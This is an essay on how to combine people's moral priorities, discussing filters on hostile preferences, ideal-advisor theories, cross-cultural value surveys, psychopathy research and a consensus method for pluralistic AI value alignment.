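Treating someone fairly is different from counting his moral priorities. One argument for excluding Victor confuses the two by assuming that we count people's priorities out of fairness, and that we needn't be fair to someone who wouldn't be fair to us. Suppose four people lost in the woods find a pie, and one of them doesn't care about fairness. The other three should still give him a quarter, because he is as hungry as they are, but they needn't take his advice on how to divide it. Likewise, if one man thinks slavery is right and another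 thinks it is wrong, the second has no reason to conclude that slavery is acceptable half the time.

We can therefore count Victor's well-being in full and ignore his moral opinions. This is a reasonable policy for someone who already values fairness, but it can't show that fairness is valuable, because we used fairness to decide whose opinions to count. The decision to include people in the first place also relies on fairness. If asked why the council should listen to everyone and not only to its own members, we would probably answer that anything else would be unfair.

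### A trillion torturers

Counting everyone without a filter can have terrible results. Suppose a universe contains one human and a trillion beings who want only to torture her. If we scale everyone's utilities from 0 to 1, torture scores a trillion and leaving her alone scores 1. Even if her preference counted a billion times as much as any one of theirs, torture would still score a thousand times higher.

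Other rules don't protect her either. The product of utilities is zero whether she is tortured or left alone, because each outcome leaves somebody at zero. If we allow gambles, the product is highest when the chance of torture is N / (N + 1), where N is the number of torturers, so her chance of escape is about one in a trillion. Limited aggregation doesn't help, because it would protect her only if the torturers' claims were weak. They want nothing else, so on a 0-to-1 scale each of their preferences is as strong as hers.

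We might deny that the torturers gain anything. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that only satisfying the second kind of desire benefits a person. He discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees, for no reason and without finding it appealing. Turning on another radio does him no good. If the torturers are like this, a sum of well-being gives their desires no weight, and the human outweighs them by 1 to 0.

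But we can also imagine torturers who delight in torture. The sum then comes out in their favour again, whether it adds preferences or pleasures. Most people would still say it would be bad for the torturers to get what they want, and very few would change their minds if we added another trillion torturers. To agree with most people and keep the sum, we have to remove the desire to torture before we add.

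### Removing hostile desires

In the 1970s, Harsanyi proposed excluding preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, while still counting the same person's other preferences. A torturer's taste for music, for example, would still count. He argued that utilitarians count other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite.

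Anyone who adds up preferences needs a reason to care whether other people get what they want. If that reason is goodwill towards everyone, it is also a reason to ignore malicious preferences. This argument starts from a moral premise, but it doesn't exclude people for disagreeing with us. Someone with a different reason for counting preferences, such as the belief that each citizen deserves an equal say, would need a different argument for ignoring malicious ones.

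The filter also leaves open whether a person's deleted points should go to her other priorities. Suppose Vera gives 30 of her 100 points to seeing her neighbour suffer and 70 to building a park, while Will gives 80 to a library that would take up the same land. If we delete Vera's 30 points, the library wins by 80 to 70. If we then scale her remaining points back up to 100, so that she has as many as everyone else, the park wins by 100 to 80. Harsanyi's idea that we exclude only the hostile part of a person suggests leaving her with 70. But that reduces her influence over parks because of her feelings about her neighbour.

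It can also be hard to tell which desires are hostile. Wanting higher status than others looks harmless, and wanting others to have lower status looks malicious, but one person's rise in rank is another's fall. If Will's utility is his own income minus his neighbour's, we could delete the negative weight on his neighbour's income. But if we call the difference "status", his utility has a single positive weight, so we would have nothing to delete.

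Punishment raises a similar problem. If we ignore only desires for others to suffer for its own sake, we can still count a wish to punish criminals in order to deter crime. We might also count a victim's wish for retribution, as something owed to that victim. But we would have to ignore the view that justice requires the guilty to suffer even if nobody benefits. We would then be excluding a serious moral position with a long history before we start counting. And if we exclude only malice, we might still count the priorities of a serial killer who kills only people he considers evil and sincerely believes he is improving the world.

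In the 1980s, the political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering" preferences, and tried to justify it by what people themselves want. People have preferences about their own preferences, and many would be ashamed to defend in public what they want in private. If Vera wishes she were less spiteful, that wish justifies excluding her spite. This argument relies less on an outside moral standard than Harsanyi's does. But it gives no reason to exclude the desires of a torturer who is proud of them, and it would exclude desires that people have only been taught to be ashamed of, like those of the gay man disgusted by his own attractions.

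### Preferences about other people's lives

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude much more than malice. He would count personal preferences, about what we ourselves enjoy, but not external preferences, about what other people should have. Suppose a town can build a swimming pool or a theatre, and 300 swimmers and 400 theatregoers each give 10 points to the project they would use. The theatre wins by 4,000 to 3,000. But if another 200 residents, who never swim but admire athletes, also give the pool 10 points each, the pool wins by 5,000 to 4,000. Dworkin thought this treated the theatregoers unfairly, because the swimmers got extra support from people who approved of them, on top of their own.

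H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that nobody in such a case is counted twice, because each of the 200 admirers has one preference and we count it once. Ignoring that preference because it agrees with a swimmer's, he argued, would itself fail to treat people as equals.

Which of them is right depends on whether we are adding well-being or moral judgements. The admirers' points belong in a total of moral judgements, but they belong in a total of well-being only if the pool would benefit the admirers. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, treats these as separate problems that need different kinds of laundering. He thinks a preference bears on a person's well-being only if it is self-interested, while moral preferences have to be impartial. Ana has no children, so her objection to the lottery can pass the moral test and fail the self-interest test. A parent's wish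 for a place for her own daughter may do the reverse. Applying Dworkin's filter to moral priorities would remove nearly everything that Ana, Ben and Chloe were asked about.

Even for well-being, counting only desires about oneself leaves out too much. Someone who has longed all year for her team to win the championship seems to benefit when it does, although the desire isn't about her. But counting everything a person prefers is too broad. Heathwood describes two friends who both badly want the last slice of pizza. One pretends to be full and lets the other have it. He craves the slice all evening but never regrets his choice. On the whole he got what he most wanted, but it would be odd to say that he acted in his own interest. Heathwood's solution is to look at how a person wants something, not whom the desire concerns. The fan is drawn to her team's victory, while the man who gave up the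 pizza merely thinks that doing so was right.

Dworkin later gave a narrower argument that works better for moral priorities. Suppose many residents love Sarah and want her preferences to count twice as much as anybody else's. If we count this wish, Sarah may get more than an equal share of influence, even though the procedure was supposed to give everyone the same. Likewise, counting a Nazi's wish that Jews should count for less may give Jews less than an equal share. A council that gives everyone 100 points has already rejected both views, so it would contradict itself if it let them change the result.

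This filter removes opinions about whose preferences should count and keeps opinions about freedom, fairness and loyalty. It requires no assumptions beyond those the council has already made. But it doesn't stop the trillion torturers, because they needn't think that their victim counts for less than they do, and they would be content to let her have one vote.

### Weighting by intensity

A natural way to combine the preferences of all humanity is to weight each person's utilities by some measure of how intensely they feel, add the results and choose the option with the highest total. One worry is that many people have preferences about how others behave, such as which religion they practise. Suppose 900 residents each give 5 points to making a minority of 100 follow the majority's religion, and each member of the minority gives 40 points to being left alone. The majority wins by 4,500 to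 4,000, though each of its members cares only an eighth as much as each member of the minority.

If we remove all preferences about other people, the minority wins by 4,000 to nothing, but we also remove the wish that others should have basic human rights and most opinions about how to organise a society. If the 900 had instead wanted to protect the minority from a powerful gang, we would have discarded their support.

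One possible compromise is to remove only preferences for others to be worse off, but this has the problems we saw with Harsanyi's version. It also wouldn't help here if the majority sincerely believes that conversion will save the minority's souls.

People might agree to a filter themselves. Suppose delegates for every moral view met in a parliament and bargained over which preferences to count. Since people often care more about running their own lives than about running other people's, most delegates might vote to ignore preferences about others. This would be less circular than a filter chosen by a philosopher, because it relies on what people already want.

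Relying on everyone to agree to a rule against interference works less well than it first appears. Suppose a town has ten religious groups of 100 people each. Every resident gives L points to the freedom of their own group and c points to interfering with each of the other nine. A resident gains L from the rule and loses 9c, so she will support it if L is greater than 9c. Without the rule, the sum allows interference with a group if the other 900 residents' points, 900c, exceed the group's own 100L, which happens when 9c is greater than L. So everyone would agree to the rule only when the sum would have protected them without it.

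The agreement would still improve on majority voting, in which 900 people with mild preferences outvote 100 with strong ones whatever c is. But with groups of 900 and 100, as before, each member of the larger group loses 5 points by accepting the filter and gets nothing in return. They have a selfish reason to agree only if they expect to be in the minority on some other question.

### Is the good whatever informed people would prefer?

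So far we have treated a total of people's priorities as a way to make decisions or learn what is good. On some theories, people's preferences also make things good. Adler discusses "ideal-advisor" theories, on which one outcome is morally better than another because a community of people would prefer it under suitable conditions. The philosopher Roderick Firth, for example, held in 1952 that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine anything, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent.

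These theories explain how we can be wrong about morality and still be motivated by it. We can be wrong because our present preferences may differ from those we would have if better informed. We are motivated because we usually care what people like ourselves would want after thinking calmly with all the facts.

They also offer a new answer about Victor. If every existing person is an advisor, Victor is one too, but only the preferences he would have if he were rational, well informed and impartial count, so nobody has to exclude him. This answer depends on the word "impartial", which sounds like a moral term. If we need to know what is fair before we can say who is impartial, the theory is as circular as the councillor's.

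Adler replies on behalf of these theories that a moral word can refer to an ordinary psychological state. People used the word "water" long before they knew it referred to H₂O. Likewise, we might discover which state of mind the word "impartial" refers to by combining what everyone who understands the word knows about it with the findings of psychology. This shows that these theories needn't be circular, but it helps less when people disagree about the word, a problem that had no equivalent in chemistry. Someone who thinks an impartial person would care about chickens as much as children will pick out a different state of mind from someone who doesn't.

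The idealised advisors might also disagree with one another, and then we have to combine their preferences. The philosopher Michael Smith argues that fully rational people would all agree about what is desirable, because a rational desire must have a justification that other people could accept. Adler thinks this view is reasonable but doesn't follow from the idea of rationality itself. A person could have all the facts, ignore her own position in society and favour much higher taxes because equality fits the deepest values she grew up with. Someone with a different upbringing could reason just as well and reach a different conclusion.

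### What follows if the advisors disagree

Adler asks what could make one outcome better than another if the advisors can disagree in every possible way. He allows some outcomes to be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. He then sets conditions much like Arrow's:

- If all advisors strictly prefer x to y, x is better.
- If all of them find x at least as good as y, then x is at least as good.
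- It makes no difference which advisor holds which preferences.
- Whether x is better than y depends only on how the advisors rank those two.

He proves that with three or more outcomes, only one rule meets these conditions and always gives a consistent ranking:

x is at least as good as y if, and only if, every advisor finds x at least as good as y.

Majority voting also satisfies the four conditions, but it can produce a cycle, as it did when we changed our three residents' rankings. The unanimity rule can't, because if everyone finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then everyone also finds x at least as good as z.

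The drawback is that the rule cannot rank two options when any two advisors strictly disagree about them. Suppose the residents' original rankings, based on their points for freedom, fairness and loyalty, stayed the same after idealisation. If Ana and Ben were the only advisors, parental choice and the lottery would both be better than favouring families with long ties, but neither would be better than the other. If Chloe were also an advisor, no policy would be better than any other. If eight billion advisors preferred one outcome and a single advisor preferred another, the two outcomes would be incomparable.

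Deciding whom to exclude matters much more under the unanimity rule than under a sum. One Victor barely moves an average, but if a single idealised advisor still liked torture, a world with torture would be no worse than an otherwise identical world without it. Adler finds it hard to believe that any idealised advisor would prefer a world in which someone tortures 100,000 babies to one in which nobody does. He finds disagreement easier to imagine when the choice is between causing physical injury, loss of liberty and pain. If the advisors can't disagree in every possible way about torture, rules other than unanimity might work for that question. But he also thinks the same pattern of preferences should give the same result whatever the subject. So if every pattern is possible on enough other subjects, the unanimity rule applies to torture too.

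Adding up the advisors' preferences would avoid this gap, because a sum takes into account how strong each preference is. Adler doubts that moral preferences have strengths of the right kind. We readily say that curing Ron's headaches would make a bigger difference to his life than a new television would, but it would be strange to say that Phyllis, who believes in animal rights, would be "morally better off" than the sceptical Francine if the government regulated factory farms. He also thinks we ordinarily call one outcome better than another without supposing that outcomes have degrees of moral goodness.

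He seems right about Phyllis and Francine, and this is a problem for adding Ana's moral priorities to Chloe's. But people do compare the sizes of moral differences. Nearly everyone would say that going from a white lie to a murder is a bigger step than going from one white lie to two. Ana could also tell us which gambles between policies she thinks morally acceptable, as she did when we measured her utilities. So one person's moral preferences can have relative strengths even if nothing in ordinary speech lets us compare them with another person's. To add moral preferences together, we would then need to normalise them or make some other moral decision about how much each person counts.

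Another option is to drop the condition that a comparison depends only on how the advisors rank the two outcomes, and to give each outcome points for its place in every advisor's ranking. The moral comparison between two policies would then depend on what the advisors think of a third, which Adler finds odd, at least when the question is which is better and not which to choose. But he concedes that the unanimity rule may leave too many outcomes incomparable, and that this could be a good enough reason to give up the condition.

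### Looking for what humanity would agree on

Yudkowsky used a similar idealisation in 2004 when he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and act on the wishes they would then share. This is a plan for building a machine and needn't be a theory of what makes things good. Yudkowsky thinks people may share a moral standard that none of them has fully worked out, and extrapolating their wishes would be a way to discover what that standard implies.

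The plan needs more agreement on some questions than on others. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* predicts that people's extrapolated wishes would mostly agree about enslaving others and agree less about chocolate and vanilla ice cream. People can sensibly settle questions like the ice cream one for themselves, by living different lives. The school lottery falls in between, because reasonable people disagree about it but the town can't have a different admissions system for each resident.

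A participant in the discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?* objects that having a human morality doesn't commit anyone to a weighted sum of all the moralities that humans could arrive at. The total might horrify the objector even if every part of it were human. This objection is serious if the total is supposed to tell the objector what is good, but not if it is supposed to be a fair compromise, since compromises often disappoint people.

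### Could everyone prefer the wrong thing?

The main alternative to ideal-advisor theories is the view that morality consists of things like fairness, happiness and freedom, which are good no matter how many people care about them. On this view, Victor doesn't care about morality. He no more has a different morality than someone who likes cotton has his own kind of wool. A contributor to the discussion of *By Which It May Be Judged* likewise wants to talk about fairness itself, whatever other people mean by the word "fair".

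Counting how many people hold a value doesn't show whether it is good. Suppose a disaster killed everyone except you and some sociopaths, and you found one of them torturing an animal. You would still think it was wrong, even if the other survivors voted that it was acceptable, and you would stop him if you safely could.

An ideal-advisor theorist can agree with all of this, because the survivors' actual votes don't settle anything on her theory either. The two views disagree about what would be right if everyone's idealised preferences were different. Adler treats the rule linking preferences to moral facts as a kind of natural law, which also covers preferences the advisors don't actually have. So if it were possible for all of them to be rational, informed and impartial and still prefer torture, torture would be better. On the view that morality is a fixed set of concepts, torture would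 still be wrong, and the advisors would not care. The theorist's best reply is that no impartial person could prefer torture, but that reply depends heavily on how she defines "impartial".

The reason for treating people equally also differs between the two views. Adler argues that if preferences make things good, each advisor should have the same influence. If preferences are only evidence of what is good, some people's preferences may be better evidence than others'. People's errors may also have a common source, as they probably did in societies where nearly everyone accepted slavery. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.1, the average opinion of 1,000 people is only about as reliable as that of ten people whose errors are independent.

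### How could anyone tell which list is right?

If morality is a fixed set of concepts, which concepts belong to it? Suppose Sam's list includes freedom but not cooperation, and George's includes cooperation but not freedom. Then at least one of them is wrong. But what would they expect to observe if Sam were right that they wouldn't observe if George were?

If Sam's list is closer than George's to the standard people already have in their heads, Sam should find it easier to persuade them. This should hold in many different cultures, and his advantage should be larger in societies that reason well. His list should also fit better with the theories of philosophers who have tried to make our moral ideas consistent.

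These are real tests, and George could pass them instead. But they all measure what people would come to accept after reflection, which is what an ideal-advisor theory says goodness is. They also bring back the problem of exclusion, because Sam doesn't have to persuade sociopaths, and somebody has to decide which societies reason well. A Pebblesorter can check whether 91 is prime by dividing it by 7, whatever the other Pebblesorters think, but nobody has found a similar check for whether freedom belongs on the list.

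We could ask many separate teams to work out the correct list of moral priorities and see whether they agreed. Agreement would be some evidence that the list was correct, but all the teams might have inherited the same mistake. Making one's moral judgements consistent doesn't guarantee that they are true either, since a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has perfectly consistent priorities.

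A sceptic may conclude that the word "moral" adds nothing here. Sam can say that he values happiness and freedom and will act on those values. If he adds that they make up morality, he only claims a higher status for them, and George can claim the same for his own values. The two can cooperate on the values they share and bargain over the rest without finding out whose values are correct.

That may be enough for two people with as much in common as Ana and Ben. But the human surrounded by a trillion torturers can't rely on it, because the torturers want nothing she could offer in exchange for leaving her alone. If she says that they are doing wrong, she doesn't mean that her values would win a count, or that it would be easy to persuade her captors to accept them. The number of torturers doesn't prove her wrong, even if she can't prove that she is right.

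## How different are people's priorities, and what results when they are combined?

People in real populations have much more in common than the torturers and their victim, who share no values, at least judging by how they answer questionnaires. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a widely used survey that lists 56 or 57 values, such as freedom, equality and obedience. People rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) through 0 (not important) to −1 (opposed to my principles). Researchers then group the values into ten broad types and average the ratings within each type.

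Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared answers from 63 nations. They used samples of adults from 13 nations, most of them chosen to be at least roughly representative of a country or region, as well as about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 college students from 54. These were the average ratings:

| Type of value | Examples | Adults | Teachers | Students |
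|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | helpful, honest, loyal | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | freedom, creativity | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | equality, social justice | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | family security, social order | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | politeness, obedience | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | ambition, success | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | pleasure, enjoying life | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
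| Stimulation | daring, an exciting life | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | devoutness, humility | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | wealth, authority | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

The order is much the same in most countries. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ten averages with the averages for the other nations. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the adults, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students, where 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern.

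The main exceptions were in Africa. Black African teachers and students rated conformity highest and gave unusually little importance to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. The lowest correlation, 0.57, was for Ugandan students. Some of these samples gave unreliable answers, which probably explains part of the difference. But the African samples correlated at more than 0.9 with one another, so they seem to share a different order of priorities.

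Ana and Ben can't settle their argument with this table. Freedom is part of self-direction, equality is part of universalism, and the adults rate these two types the same.

Groups whose average ratings correlate highly can also disagree seriously. American students' averages correlate at 0.89 with those of students elsewhere, but the Americans rate hedonism (4.52) above universalism (3.77), while students worldwide rate universalism (4.25) above hedonism (3.82). The two groups might well choose differently between more pleasure and more equality.

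### Why the order might be so similar

People's ratings of values like honesty tell us something about how they behave, and not only about what they claim to value. Schwartz and Bardi cite studies in which people's ratings were related to how they voted, what they bought and whether they cooperated. To check whether the order of priorities depended on which values they listed, they also split the list randomly in half. The two halves gave ratings of the ten types of values that correlated at 0.82 on average.

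The averages leave out some items, including "true friendship", "self-respect" and "meaning in life", because people in different cultures understood them differently. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer but may make people look more alike than they are.

They suggest that the order is common because societies teach the values that help groups function. Cooperation within families and other close groups matters most, followed by productive work and then letting people satisfy some of their own desires. Concern for outsiders is useful in schools and workplaces, but it can threaten a group's solidarity during a conflict, which would explain why universalism comes below benevolence.

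If this explanation is right, people would rate kindness to those around them above justice for strangers whether or not kindness was more important. People in different countries would then agree for the same reason, one that has little to do with which order is correct.

### How much people differ within a country

To find out how much people disagree, we have to look at individuals' priorities, because averages can hide the differences. Suppose every resident of one town splits 100 points equally between freedom and fairness, while in another town half the residents give all 100 to freedom and the other half give all 100 to fairness. Both towns average 50 points for each value, but only the second is likely to have bitter arguments about issues such as schools.

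Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared people's values across countries using three sets of data: 41,968 teachers and students in 67 countries, representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and representative samples of 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries, and concluded that culture doesn't determine people's values. People everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, competence and relationships. Only conformity seemed to be a value that people share within a culture but not across cultures.

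We can measure how much of the variation lies between countries with

share between countries = variance of country averages / (variance of country averages + average variance within countries)

For example, *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) gives figures on religion for 34 countries from the European Values Study, a large survey programme. The proportion of people who consider religion important ranges from 22 per cent in the Czech Republic to 94 per cent in Georgia. If we count every country equally, the formula gives about 17 per cent of the variation as between countries and 83 per cent as between people in the same country.

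If we pick a country at random and then two of its people, there is about a 41 per cent chance that they will disagree about whether religion is important. If we pick two people from different countries, the chance is about 50 per cent. Where someone lives is therefore a weaker guide to their view than we might expect from the national figures, even on religion, where countries differ a lot.

Countries also differ more on some values than on others. In Schwartz and Bardi's student samples, the standard deviation of the national averages was 0.65 for hedonism but only 0.25 for benevolence.

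### Can a survey find a zero?

These results fit the hopeful view that people differ mainly in their priorities. But to test whether anyone lacks a desire altogether, we need a survey that can detect a priority of zero.

Rankings don't show how much a person cares about each value, or whether she cares about it at all. In the survey that the psychologist Milton Rokeach published around 1970, people ranked 18 goals, such as freedom and equality, by importance, then ranked 18 ways of behaving, such as being honest. Someone who cares deeply about all 18 goals and someone who cares only about the first could give identical rankings. The value ranked last might be one the person loves slightly less than the others, one she doesn't care about, or one she hates.

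Schwartz's scale does have a zero, labelled "not important". On average, people rated even power, the least important type of value, at about 2.4. But that average could arise if everyone cared a little about power, or if a fifth of people rated it 0 and the rest rated it 3. The scale also has seven steps above zero but only one below, so someone who loathes authority can't express this as strongly as someone who loves it.

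Ratings also aren't weights like the ones we used for Ana and Ben. If someone rates freedom 6 and equality 3, we can't conclude that she would give up two units of equality for one of freedom.

The European Social Survey (2023) measures Schwartz's ten types as well. Its questionnaire, the Human Values Scale, has 21 items, and the recommended scoring runs from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The German research institute GESIS advises researchers who compare people's priorities to use centred scores, because some people give high ratings to everything. To centre a person's scores, we subtract her own average:

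centred score = rating − the person's average rating

Suppose Paula rates nine of the ten types at 5 and power at 3, while Quentin rates nine at 3 and power at 1. Paula's average is 4.8 and Quentin's is 2.8. Both therefore have centred scores of 0.2 on nine types and −1.8 on power, even though only Quentin has said that wanting power is not like him at all.

A centred score of zero means only that a value is as important to someone as her values are on average, and a negative score needn't mean that she dislikes it. Centring treats the difference between Paula and Quentin as a difference in how they use the scale. That may be correct, but Paula may also care more about everything. When we centre scores, as when we give everyone 100 points, we choose not to count differences in how much people care overall.

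Centred scores would also make poor weights. Ana's points for freedom, fairness and loyalty are 60, 40 and 0. Subtracting her average of 33.3 gives 26.7, 6.7 and −33.3. These add up to zero, so a policy that fully achieved all three values would score 0, the same as a policy that achieved none of them.

Schwartz and Bardi adjusted their figures in a similar way, shifting each sample's averages so that their overall mean was about 4. This is sensible for comparing what nations consider more or less important, but it means we can't use a single country's figures to tell whether its people are close to zero on anything.

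### Do people high in psychopathy lack moral judgements?

Victor the sociopath is the obvious person to check for a priority that is really zero. Psychologists use "psychopathy" for a group of traits that includes lack of empathy, absence of guilt, dishonesty and poor impulse control. People can have these traits to different degrees.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined the results of 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. Others asked people to rank reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save one's wife, and measured whether they relied on general principles or on self-interest.

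The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was only 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. The correlation was 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for the reasoning tasks, and the correlation for the reasoning tasks could easily be due to chance. Results varied widely between studies. The average correlation was 0.18 in published studies but 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even 0.14 may be too high.

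The differences were somewhat larger when researchers asked which considerations people found relevant to moral questions. Across 4,294 participants, psychopathy correlated at −0.26 with concern about harm, −0.17 with fairness, −0.15 with purity and −0.14 with respect for authority. The correlation with loyalty was −0.07, too small to distinguish from chance.

A correlation of −0.26 still leaves a great deal of overlap between more and less psychopathic people. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and we divide people into two halves by psychopathy score, about 42 per cent of the more psychopathic half will have above-average concern about harm, compared with 58 per cent of the less psychopathic half. If the council excluded people because of their psychopathy scores, its total would leave out many residents with ordinary moral opinions.

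But these figures don't show that everyone cares about harm. If we subtracted 3 points from everyone's score for concern about harm, the correlation with psychopathy would stay the same, even though many more people would score zero or below. Most of the participants were students or other members of the public, and a few people like Victor could exist without much effect on the correlation.

In 2026, Petrov, Lim and Fillon published a meta-analysis of 34 studies on how Schwartz's values relate to psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. People who scored high on these traits valued success, power and novelty more, and security, tradition and other people's welfare less. Hedrih (2026), in *Dark Triad traits are associated with self-enhancement and openness-to-change values*, reports that psychopathy and Machiavellianism were linked twice as strongly as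 narcissism to low concern for others. The researchers suggest that narcissists may simply not care about others' well-being, while psychopathic people may be averse to considering it.

In our terms, this would be the difference between a priority of zero and a negative priority. That is possible, but a stronger negative correlation isn't enough to establish it. Concern for others might fall from 5 to 3 as narcissism rises and from 5 to 1 as psychopathy rises, without anyone's priority reaching zero.

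### Judging that something is wrong without caring

Psychopathic people may instead make normal moral judgements but not care about them, just as a human can recognise the Pebblesorters' correct heaps without caring about them. Marshall and colleagues mention this explanation, which other researchers proposed after finding that psychopathic offenders judged dilemmas much as other people did.

Research on empathy gives it some support. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found a correlation of −0.35 between psychopathy and affective empathy (sharing other people's feelings). That is much stronger than the 0.14 for moral judgement, though the measures are too different for a precise comparison.

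How much people's priorities differ also seems to depend on the type of harm. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy affected people's judgements about frightening others but hardly affected those about physically injuring them. A survey could therefore miss differences between people if it asked only about physical harm, or exaggerate them if it asked only about fear.

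Answers to dilemmas can be misleading too. Two people may both say they would push a man in front of a trolley to save five others, one because she cares about the five and the other because he sees nothing wrong with pushing someone. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a method that separately measures sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral rules, and a general preference for doing nothing. People high in psychopathy are consistently less sensitive to rules. In some studies they are also less sensitive to consequences, so their willingness to push the man needn't come from a greater concern for saving lives.

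This makes it harder to decide what to add up. Suppose Victor agrees that the lottery is fairer but wouldn't give up anything to make admissions fair. His answer belongs in the total if we are collecting opinions about what is right, but his weight for fairness is zero if we are adding priorities. If a questionnaire asks only whether fairness is relevant to right and wrong, we can't tell whether we have measured people's opinions or their priorities.

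### Combining the values of 34 countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues used their European figures to show how an artificial intelligence system could serve groups with different moral views. They represent each group's value system in two parts. The first contains scores, from −1 (blameworthy) to 1 (praiseworthy), for doing and for not doing each action according to each value. The second contains scores from 0 to 1 for how much the group prefers each value to each of the others, where 0.5 means indifference.

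In our example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, we assumed everyone agreed on how far each policy achieved each value. This method lets people disagree about that too. For instance, two cultures may both value respect, but one expects mourners to wear black at a funeral and the other expects white.

To combine the groups' numbers, the method looks for a consensus that is as close as possible to all of them. For a single number, such as the preference for one value over another, it chooses the c that minimises

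distance = (w₁ × |x₁ − c|ᵖ + w₂ × |x₂ − c|ᵖ + … + wₙ × |xₙ − c|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the groups' numbers, w₁ to wₙ are their influence, and p determines how much large disagreements count. If the groups have equal influence, the best c is the median (the middle number) when p is 1 and the average when p is 2. As p grows without limit, only the largest disagreement matters, so c approaches the midpoint between the lowest and highest numbers.

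The choice of p can change the policy that wins in our town. The residents give loyalty 0, 5 and 90 points, so its consensus weight is 5 if we take the median, 31.7 if we take the average and 45 if we take the midpoint. If we treat freedom and fairness in the same way and score the three policies with the resulting weights, we get:

| Consensus weights | P (parents choose) | Q (lottery) | R (long ties) |
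|---|---|---|---|
| Median (p = 1) | 40.0 | 46.0 | 22.5 |
| Average (p = 2) | 45.0 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| Midpoint of each range | 47.6 | 51.5 | 57.7 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues call the rule with p = 1 utilitarian and the rule with unlimited p egalitarian. The first label is misleading for our purposes. When we added up the residents' scores, Chloe's strong feelings about loyalty moved long ties ahead of parental choice. The rule with p = 1 takes the median, which ignores how strong her feelings are, since any number above 5 would have the same effect as her 90. The average matches our sum because it is the total divided by the number of residents.

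The label makes sense if each person's loss is proportional to the distance between her own weights and the consensus, because p = 1 then minimises the total loss. But Chloe presumably cares more about which policy the town adopts than about how closely its official weights match hers.

### How the consensus changes

The European example uses two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, adoption by same-sex couples and divorce. Lera-Leri and colleagues measure how strongly a country prefers religiosity over permissiveness by the proportion of its people who consider religion important. They take religious people's opinions of the two actions as the judgements that follow from religiosity, and other people's opinions as those that follow from permissiveness. They offer this as an illustration of the method, not as a realistic account of European values.

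These are large simplifications. The figure of 94 per cent for Georgia measures how many people consider religion important, not how much they would give up for it. Someone who doesn't consider religion important doesn't necessarily value permissiveness.

With those cautions, here are some of the results:

| | Equal influence, p = 1 | Influence by population, p = 1 | Either, unlimited p |
|---|---|---|---|
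| Preference for religiosity | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.580 |
| Adoption, judged by religiosity | −0.288 | 0.007 | −0.158 |
| Adoption, judged by permissiveness | −0.054 | 0.187 | −0.077 |
| Divorce, judged by religiosity | 0.013 | 0.123 | 0.029 |
| Divorce, judged by permissiveness | 0.318 | 0.503 | 0.234 |

With p = 1, giving larger countries more influence reverses the preference between the two values and changes the consensus on adoption from disapproval to approval, even though people's answers stay the same. This happens because most people in populous countries such as Germany, France and Britain don't consider religion important.

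The survey question behind these figures asked whether same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples. That is largely a question of fact, which we could investigate by studying how their children fare, and the answer wouldn't depend on how much influence we gave Germany. It would therefore be a mistake to read either verdict as a discovery about adoption.

The preference of 0.504 for religiosity is less informative than it looks. A majority considers religion important in exactly half of the 34 countries. When p is 1 and countries have equal influence, any number from 0.48 to 0.51 is equally close to the countries' views overall, so the method could just as well have produced a slight preference for permissiveness.

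When p is unlimited, a country's population doesn't affect the consensus. The consensus preference is 0.58, halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22, and the other 32 countries could change their figures to anything between those two without changing the result. This keeps people with unusual views from being ignored, but it lets the two most extreme countries determine the consensus by themselves.

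The same rule can leave other judgements undecided. The widest disagreement about either action is over adoption among non-religious people, whose opinions range from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland. Any consensus will be at least 0.775 away from one of these values. Since the rule depends only on the largest gap, every other gap can be that big. Religious people's consensus on divorce could therefore be anywhere from −0.215 to 0.275. Mild disapproval would fit the rule as well as the reported figure of 0.029, which looks like mild approval.

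A consensus can be close to zero even when people are not indifferent. With influence based on population and p = 1, the consensus judgement of adoption by religiosity is 0.007, but the national figures range from −0.83 in Azerbaijan to 0.54 in Iceland. If we applied a cut-off of 0.01 to the consensus, we would conclude that religious Europeans had no opinion on adoption.

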